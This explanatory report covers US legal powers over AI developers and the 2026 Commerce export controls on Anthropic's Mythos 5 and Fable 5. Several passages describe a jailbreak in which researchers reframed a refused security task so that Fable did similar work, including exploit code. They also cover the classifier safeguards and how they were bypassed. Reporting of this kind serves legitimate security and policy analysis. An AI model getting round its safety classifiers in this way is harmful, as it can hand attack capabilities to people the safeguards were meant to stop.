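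Commerce first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Antivirus software has deep access to the computer it protects and constantly receives updates from its maker. Commerce reasoned that the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, install malicious code or withhold updates. Commerce did not have to prove that any of this had happened to an American customer.

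The procedure was much more open than an "is informed" letter. Commerce sent Kaspersky an initial determination in October 2023. The company disputed it and proposed safeguards. Commerce considered them, rejected them as inadequate, and published a final determination with its reasons. Kaspersky had to stop making new sales in the United States on 20 July 2024 and stop sending updates to existing customers on 29 September. Customers could legally keep using the software, though it would protect them less well without updates.

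The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office behind the June letter to Anthropic, also ran the Kaspersky case. It let the Russian company reply before the ban, as the rules on foreign technology require. Those rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from judicial review doesn't apply to them. Commerce could use them against a chatbot that a Chinese company offers to Americans, but not against an American developer's own model, because no foreign adversary controls the developer. It has also used them to regulate a whole class of products, connected vehicles.

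### Procurement, priority orders and contracts

The government can refuse to buy from a supplier it considers a security risk. For the military, the main statute is section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and weapons. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, insert an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on or disrupt it. Senior acquisition and technology officials must recommend excluding the supplier, based on a risk assessment. The head of the department must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress.

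Export law has no such requirement to consider milder measures. The same section, however, lets the department withhold its reasons from the supplier if it finds that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them would. The supplier then can't challenge the exclusion in a bid protest or in federal court.

Section 4713 of title 41 gives federal agencies in general a similar power, but with more protection for the supplier. An agency must normally notify the supplier and give it 30 days to respond, though it can act first if the matter is urgent. The supplier can then ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic led to a dispute over what these statutes allow.

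The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly lets the president make companies supply things. He can require a company to put a government order ahead of its other work if he considers this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting that market. A hosted model would be hard to describe as scarce when the developer can serve more customers by adding chips.

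The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information, which it must generally keep confidential if the company asks. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Courts can review agency decisions under the act, but its broad wording leaves them little to enforce. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

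An agency can also negotiate contract terms on how a model must behave or what the military may do with it, and it can decline to buy if the developer refuses. Standard federal contracts let the government end them for its own convenience, without alleging fault, but it must give written notice and pay for work already done. The contractor can take a dispute to a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims, but will usually have to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion. Some military AI work uses agreements outside the standard procurement rules, where the remedies depend more on what the two sides signed. A contract gives the government no authority over the developer's other customers.

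None of these powers requires officials to prove a danger to the standard of a court trial. The table compares what each requires instead.

| Power and legal basis | What officials must find | Notice and reasons for the company | Remedy | Review in court | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list (ECRA, EAR) | A national security or foreign policy need | Public rule; no duty to take comments first | Licence by item and destination | Only claims that BIS broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers | Yes |
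| "Is informed" letter (EAR, Part 744) | For section 744.22, an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | Letter; no duty to give reasons until BIS moves to refuse a licence | Licence for specified exports | As for the control list | No |
| Interim control on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. 4817) | Technology essential to national security | Public comment when agencies identify the technology; the control can come by letter | Licence | As for the control list | The control need not be |
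| Emergency powers (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | Usually after the fact | Blocked transactions and property | Yes, with heavy deference | Yes |
| Foreign technology rules (Executive Order 13873) | Link to a foreign adversary, plus undue or unacceptable risk | Initial finding and a chance to reply | Ban or conditions | Yes, with heavy deference | Yes, if Commerce bans the transaction |
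| Military supply chain exclusion (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Exclusion necessary; nothing less intrusive reasonably available | The department can withhold reasons | Exclusion from work on national security systems | None if the department lawfully withholds its reasons | No duty |
| Civilian and military supply chain exclusion (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Exclusion necessary; nothing less intrusive reasonably available | 30 days to respond, unless urgent | Exclusion from an agency's purchases | D.C. Circuit | No duty |
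| Defense Production Act | Necessary or appropriate for national defence; more for civilian markets | Order to the company | Priority supply, allocation or disclosure to the government | Yes, but broad wording | No general duty |
| Contract termination | The government's own convenience | Written notice; no fault needed | End of the contract, with payment for work done | Appeals board or Court of Federal Claims | No general duty |

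## What happened when Commerce put export controls on two AI models?

On 12 June 2026 Commerce used an "is informed" letter to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model. Anthropic took both models offline that night. A limited set of organisations could use Mythos 5 again after 26 June, but Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Officials said the company had released a dangerous product and wouldn't fix it. Anthropic said the government had recalled its product over a minor bypass that gave users nothing they couldn't get from older models.

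### One model in two versions

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the public version, Fable 5, needed classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April so that defenders could fix important software before attackers found the flaws.

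Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to err on the side of blocking. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Before the release, outside researchers who were offered bounties spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and said it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. An administration official later complained that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

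By then Glasswing had damaged relations with Washington. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Other news accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access soon after the government asked.

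According to Axios, the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks before it imposed them. The NSA was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Officials were therefore considering controls before they heard about any flaw in Fable's safeguards.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon researchers found a way around those safeguards within days of the release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the bypass on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that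 evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He had been leading the response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. The White House asked the NSA to help review the bypass. The NSA replied that it believed users could remove Fable's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

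On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. President Trump personally authorised the export restriction, according to Quartz (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

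Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil" penalties, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The Bloomberg story carried by NewsTimes (2026) reported that he gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he did mention a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulations cover without giving the facts behind it.

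The order did not formally restrict American users. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time whether a user was American, so the company shut both models down for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted this result and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. Officials' first demand on Friday afternoon, that Anthropic take the models down altogether, supports this. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official also told reporters the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences.

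### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's account in a post that Fortune (2026) reported, and other officials added to it anonymously. Anthropic replied in its statement of 12 June and, after two weeks of testing, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Question | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It unlocked dangerous cyber abilities, and the NSA believed users could strip away the guardrails | It was narrow, and allowed only routine defensive work |
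| Could other models do the same? | No other model surpassed the bar that Mythos set | Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight tested could write the same demonstration of an attack |
| Had the government cleared Fable? | Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June | The government tested Fable and approved its release |
| How did the company respond? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the model or withdraw it | It did not refuse to resolve the issue, and the government gave it only verbal evidence |

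The most detailed outside account of Amazon's findings comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers then reframed the task and, with several manual steps, got it to do similar work. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and thinks no developer could block it without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic had given her the paper and asked for her opinion, so she isn't wholly disinterested, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee at Commerce.

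Her description differs slightly from Anthropic's. She describes scripts that test whether a repair has worked, while Anthropic says that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The same code could do both. Security teams call such code a proof of concept, and Amazon's concerns centred on it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. On 12 June it had said only that the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which made the bypass sound milder.

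Anthropic's comparison with other models is harder to dismiss. The company found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's paper could repeat them, so a false claim would risk being exposed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, also said the findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models.

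Anthropic's argument doesn't fully answer the administration, because it compared what users had got out of Fable with what other models offered, while officials were worried about what Fable could do if its safeguards failed. A bypass that produces only commonplace results might still work on more dangerous tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* defends intervention on this ground, arguing that if users can easily jailbreak Fable, the risks could be large enough to prompt government action if another technology posed them. CyberScoop reports that a second researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable within days of its release.

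The dispute is therefore about whether Amazon's technique, or an extension of it, could give access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic says it did not, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June. The NSA apparently thought the guardrails could be removed, but officials passed on this conclusion without the tests behind it. Outsiders don't know which tasks the NSA tried, so they can't tell whether it had found something worse than Amazon did or was more worried by the same result.

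Independent evidence about the safeguards is mixed. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them before release. The company has a testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so some government testing is very likely. It is less clear whether the government approved the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that it did, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials had received several notices of the launch and had not objected. No law required approval or specified who could give it, and the executive order that Anthropic supposedly failed to honour was a week old and voluntary.

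Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It published this on the day Commerce lifted the controls, when it had a strong incentive to present the settlement as a vindication. The claim is still awkward for Commerce, because CAISI is part of the department. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the June letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, and Kessler replied that assessment was a job for another part of Commerce, CAISI. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said that it didn't need one.

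The NSA and CAISI could both be right, because Fable's safeguards may have been stronger than any other model's and still breakable by a skilled attacker. The government then had to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and Commerce hadn't published a threshold. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

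The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. It does not explain why Commerce restricted Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a concern that an organisation linked to China might already have used Mythos, and this would explain the restriction. A control on foreign recipients makes more sense as a response to that concern than to a faulty safeguard. However, Semafor could not establish which organisation it was or how it had gained access, and Anthropic says it had always worked closely with the government when expanding access to Mythos.

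### How Anthropic got its models back

Talks began the next day. On Saturday Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. Senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, and Commerce planned to meet them on Monday. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan.

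Anthropic had difficulty knowing what would satisfy the government. On the first night, an official said the model must stay offline, perhaps for a few weeks, until federal systems were better protected, a condition outside the company's control. Over the following days, the press reported that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". By contrast, an airline with a grounded aircraft can read what it must repair in a public directive.

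On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his decision that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The organisations, which were named in an annex, could give access to their foreign employees, and Anthropic could give access to its own. DW describes the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms, while Reddie mentions major companies and government agencies. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

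The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. A safety regulator concerned about a faulty safeguard would probably have started with Fable, but an export-control office looks mainly at who will receive an item. Commerce could vet a list of organisations far more easily than it could vet the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that a model would reach the wrong users. The partial release also showed that Commerce could write a control with exceptions. It could have exempted vetted American companies and Anthropic's staff on 12 June, although Anthropic would still have needed a way to identify them.

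Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He cited a new BIS evaluation of diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes him as saying that Commerce had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This is the language of a licensing authority, though no statute required Anthropic to seek approval for a release.

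Two things had changed by then. First, with the government's help, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives a more precise figure than the company does, 99.9%. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, Fable may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

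It is unclear how much this improved safety. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and in Anthropic's own tests Opus 4.8 could do everything in Amazon's report. If the company is right, the repair mainly changed which model answered, and users faced more refusals as a result. If the NSA was right that users could remove the guardrails, they could still find other techniques after one was blocked. The best argument for the classifier is that it blocked the only technique Amazon had demonstrated, and that CAISI had tested it before the public could use it.

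The second change was a set of promises from Anthropic. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted by Reuters in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company agreed to detect and address security risks, report any malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

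The company's own version of the promises goes further. The company says it will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It says it will also report significant jailbreaks quickly and share its intelligence on attackers before publishing it. It also promised dedicated research teams, computing power for government tests, and work on a common industry standard, which began with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks by severity.

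Most of these commitments concern models that did not yet exist, so the government got much more than a fix to Fable. It also kept some influence after the order ended. On the day Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5. In July Kessler told Congress that developers who ignored the voluntary process now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

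### Who paid for the shutdown

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to "hundreds of millions of people". This probably includes everyone who could have opened the model, since few can have come to rely on it in less than four days. They could still use Anthropic's other models. But some business customers had found large gains. The payments company Stripe reported that in early testing Fable took one day to make a change to a 50-million-line codebase that would have taken a team more than two months. Herrera and Nolan consider the controls an existential threat to Anthropic, which had recently raised $65 billion and filed to list its shares.

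The order also interfered with work inside Anthropic. Many of its employees were born abroad and needed the models for their jobs. Anthropic has not said how many were foreign nationals under export law, a category that excludes permanent residents. The order barred the foreign nationals from using the models, which some of them may have helped build. Commerce exempted them two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

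Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Stamos asking the administration to reverse its decision. They feared that developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders need. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. He meant that restricting one model would not stop attackers, though a more cautious official might see his demonstration as a reason to restrict the other models too. Defenders still had problems after the models returned, and in a later post Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and slow the repair of flawed software.

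Allied governments lost access on the same terms as adversaries. Anthropic was already keeping its models from adversaries, so the order's main new effect abroad was to cut off friendly countries. Axios reported that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but nobody has published an estimate of the damage. Since the controls covered foreign governments, they would also have shut out UK AISI, one of the bodies that had tested Fable's safeguards for Anthropic.

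The order also clashed with the administration's trade policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 President Trump created a programme to sell American AI systems to allies, with faster reviews of export licences. Eleven months later, foreign buyers could see that Washington might withdraw an American model overnight. At the G7 summit in France, held during the shutdown, Amodei sat across the table from Trump on 17 June and urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in how they regulate AI.

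### Was the order retaliation?

Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the government had acted out of concern for safety or was trying to "crush a company it dislikes". Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply chain risk, and Sacks had accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Officials complained to reporters as much about the company's behaviour as about its model. One spoke of "recklessness" to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and the administration dismissed the security expert Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat".

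Sacks denied any connection between the export controls and the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios that the two matters were completely unrelated. According to IAPP, a senior official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Officials said they singled out Anthropic because no other company had released a model this capable, and that any other model at the level of Mythos would also have to go through the administration.

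The sequence of events fits the denial fairly well. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. The White House had been repairing relations with the company since the Pentagon dispute, and had approved more than a hundred organisations for Mythos. Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks, although keeping them would have hurt Anthropic badly just before its public share sale.

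Mistrust probably affected the decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that if Anthropic had taken the bypass seriously and moved to fix it or pause access, "this would have never happened". Any regulator can fairly consider a developer's willingness to make repairs, but on this account a more deferential company could have kept the same model, with the same bypass, on the market while it worked on a fix. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under President George W. Bush, blamed improvisation and warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that BIS was also allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

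## Was the export-control order lawful?

Commerce can probably require a licence before a company gives a foreign person a model's weights, but it had a much weaker legal basis for treating ordinary use of a hosted model as an export. No court appears to have ruled on either point. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order, then dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls.

If the case had gone ahead, the judge could have ruled on whether Commerce had the power it claimed, but not on whether the department weighed the danger from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sensibly, because Congress exempted export controls from that kind of review. Whether Commerce had that power depends on the provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited and on whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

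### The provisions that Lutnick cited

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which concerns foreign military intelligence, and on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a further group that includes Iran and North Korea. Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a nurse in Denmark as well as a Russian intelligence officer.

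The government can reasonably reply that the rule covers the intelligence bodies of listed countries "wherever located", and that it covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Russian officer could open an account from Denmark under a false name, and since Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users apart, any foreign account might have carried that risk. But a licence requirement for every foreigner is hard to describe as a control on "specific exports", and the same reasoning would cover almost anything sold online. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

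Harvard Law Review also objects that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The rule defines those uses narrowly, as work on certain military items. This objection is weaker than it looks, because BIS can also act on the risk that an item will reach a listed country's military intelligence service, whatever the service wants it for.

Section 4817, the emerging-technology provision, limits interim controls to technologies that agencies have identified together, after public comment. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Commerce's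 own letter needed no interagency review, S&P Global reported. That may be right under section 744.22, but section 4817 itself requires agencies to work together on identifying the technology. This ground probably fails unless Commerce had already put these models, or a category that includes them, through that process.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in the 0Y521 series, a temporary part of the control list for items it has not finished classifying. Other developers could then see which technical capabilities require a licence. But a listing would only identify the controlled item. Commerce would still have to show that someone exports that item when a customer types a question.

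### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A company makes a "deemed export" if it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" it, or when people exchange it orally or in writing.

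These definitions distinguish users abroad from foreign users in the United States, whom Lutnick's order treated alike. For a customer in Paris, a court would ask whether an item left the United States, while for a French student in Boston it would ask whether Anthropic released technology or source code to her.

A letter can restrict an item that isn't on the control list, but information that doesn't meet the definition of "technology" is outside the EAR. Mayer Brown explains that technology means information necessary for developing, producing or using something else. Plans for a missile engine qualify because someone needs them to build the engine. Lutnick didn't name any product that someone needs Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use.

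He also wrote of controlling the "model", which could mean its weights, its answers, or access to it while it runs. The legal result depends on which he meant.

| What Commerce might control | Foreign national in the United States | User abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Deemed export if the person inspects them and they count as technology | Export if a copy goes abroad |
| Outputs | Deemed export if the answer is controlled technology or source code | Export if the answer is controlled technology or software |
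| Access to the running model | No release, on BIS's 2016 reading | Nothing leaves the country except the answers |

### Weights

The government's case is easiest to make for model weights. If Anthropic copied them to a server in Singapore, it would be transmitting an item out of the United States. If it let a foreign engineer in California study them, it would probably be making a deemed export.

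The deemed-export rule excludes object code, which complicates the case of the engineer. Weights resemble object code because a computer runs them and people can barely read them. If a court treated them as object code, Anthropic could share them with foreign staff inside the United States without a licence, though it still couldn't freely send them abroad. The government could answer that the AI Diffusion Rule, which was still in the regulations in June, had classified weights as technology.

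Even if the government won this argument, a control on weights would barely affect customers, who never receive the weights. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

### Access to a running model

A customer who uses a hosted model never sees its weights, source code or design. In a 2016 Federal Register rule, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. The definition of release had not changed by August 2026, two months after the order.

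BIS also said in 2016 that the EAR "do not control services as such", with two exceptions, for Americans' work on certain weapons programmes and for servicing items involved in a violation. Neither these exceptions nor the later control on support for foreign military intelligence covers service to the foreign public. But Anthropic could not win just by calling Fable a service, because BIS added that its controls on goods, software and technology apply even when a company supplies them as part of a service. A court would have to decide whether the service delivered a controlled item.

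BIS's advisory opinions on cloud software also favour Anthropic. Mayer Brown counts three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies widely relied on them, and they were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

A government lawyer could argue that if a copy of Fable needs a licence, so does the password or key that lets a foreign customer use it. Under wording that dates from December 2024, after the cloud opinions, the EAR control a software licence key in the same way as the software it unlocks. This gives the argument some support, but a licence key normally unlocks a program that the customer runs, whereas an Anthropic account lets the customer ask Anthropic to run the model. If BIS thought the new wording covered cloud accounts, it is also odd that it left the three cloud opinions in place.

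If access is not an export, the order may have been lawful but much narrower than people assumed. Lutnick required a licence for the "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could have argued that these words covered only copies of the weights, and kept serving foreign customers. But its executives would have risked prosecution if a court disagreed. They would also have known that Commerce meant the order to cover more than copies. When Lutnick exempted trusted partners on 26 June, he again described giving them the model as an export, even though they were only going to use it, according to a letter quoted by Axios.

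### Outputs as controlled technology

The government can avoid the problem with access by focusing on the model's answers, which Anthropic certainly sends to its users. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something the EAR cover, such as software for cyberattacks. If Mythos wrote working attack code for a customer in another country, Anthropic would have sent that code abroad, and it shouldn't matter that the customer asked for it by prompt rather than by email.

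This is probably the government's best argument, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and a contract summary doesn't become controlled technology just because the same model could have written an exploit. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not mention outputs or say which controlled items they might help produce. Answers that nobody has requested yet also seem to be only potential access, which BIS said was not a release.

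Commerce would therefore have to defend the order as a precaution. It could argue that Anthropic's filters didn't reliably stop dangerous answers, so the only way to prevent unlicensed exports was to stop foreign use altogether. Rozenshtein notes that this defence depends on how well the filters worked, which Anthropic and the government dispute. The defence is also easier to make for Mythos, which had no cybersecurity filters, than for Fable. For either model, the government would have to explain how a power to license exports lets it prohibit a much larger number of harmless transactions in advance.

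### Distillation

Distillation means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on its answers. The second model can acquire some of the first one's abilities without anyone copying the weights. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access therefore amounts to a release. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models this way.

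The essay replies that engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code too, yet the EAR don't treat giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export, so the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't count as a release either. This comparison works for the student in Boston but not for the customer in Paris, because sending object code abroad is an export. There, Anthropic would need the simpler argument that it hasn't sent a copy of the model anywhere.

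A court might view actual distillation differently. If a rival laboratory collected millions of answers and used them to reproduce a controlled ability, the court might accept that the answers, taken together, revealed technology. That could justify limits on bulk use or a licence requirement for particular laboratories, but it wouldn't justify cutting off someone who asks ten questions a week.

### How much would a court defer?

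Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, and the government could have shown a court classified evidence about who might misuse the models. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. But in the same dispute, a federal judge in California appeared unconvinced that the Pentagon was responding to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*.

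Judicial deference would help Commerce more on the facts, such as whether Russian intelligence was likely to get hold of Mythos, than on the meaning of "release". In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous, and to reject a new reading that unfairly surprises regulated companies. Commerce adopted its new reading in a private letter, after years of publicly taking the opposite view.

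Judges have also been less willing to accept an agency's reading of a statute since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told them to interpret statutes themselves. But the Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and export controls are exempt from most of that act, so Commerce could argue that the older, more deferential approach still applies to it.

### Published software and informational materials

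The EAR's exception for published software and technology applies only if the developer does not restrict their further distribution. The rule lists subscriptions open to anyone as an example of publication. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly claim this exception because it had offered Fable to the public.

The exception fits an open-weight model much better than Fable, because Fable's subscribers never received the software. Anthropic also kept its models from adversaries, so they weren't available to everyone. The exception doesn't apply to Mythos at all, because Mythos was available only to selected organisations.

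The exception is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's main argument. If using Fable doesn't give customers the model, selling access to the public doesn't publish it. Anthropic could still raise the exception as a fallback, arguing that if each use releases the model, a company that offers it to hundreds of millions of people has published it. The government would find that argument awkward to answer, but it would probably still fail because the exception requires unrestricted sharing.

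Lutnick didn't rely on the emergency economic powers law, but that law's exception for informational materials, the Berman Amendment, also limits interim controls on emerging technology. The exception could therefore invalidate one of his two grounds for the order without affecting the other, the military-intelligence rule.

### What Congress has and hasn't authorised

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency exercises a new power of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

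Before the June order, Commerce had never claimed that using a hosted model was an export, and the claim could cover foreign customers of most American cloud software. *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes this as an expansion from transfers of sensitive technology to "mere usage". The government could defend the order by saying that it restricted only two models from one company, under a statute that Congress deliberately wrote in broad terms for national security. A court might accept this if it looked only at the order's own terms, but the legal theory behind the order would cover much more than those two models.

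The Remote Access Security Act makes the government's position harder to defend. The bill, which had passed the House but was still pending in Congress when Lutnick acted, would let BIS regulate remote access to items that the EAR already cover. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS needed more authority to control such access.

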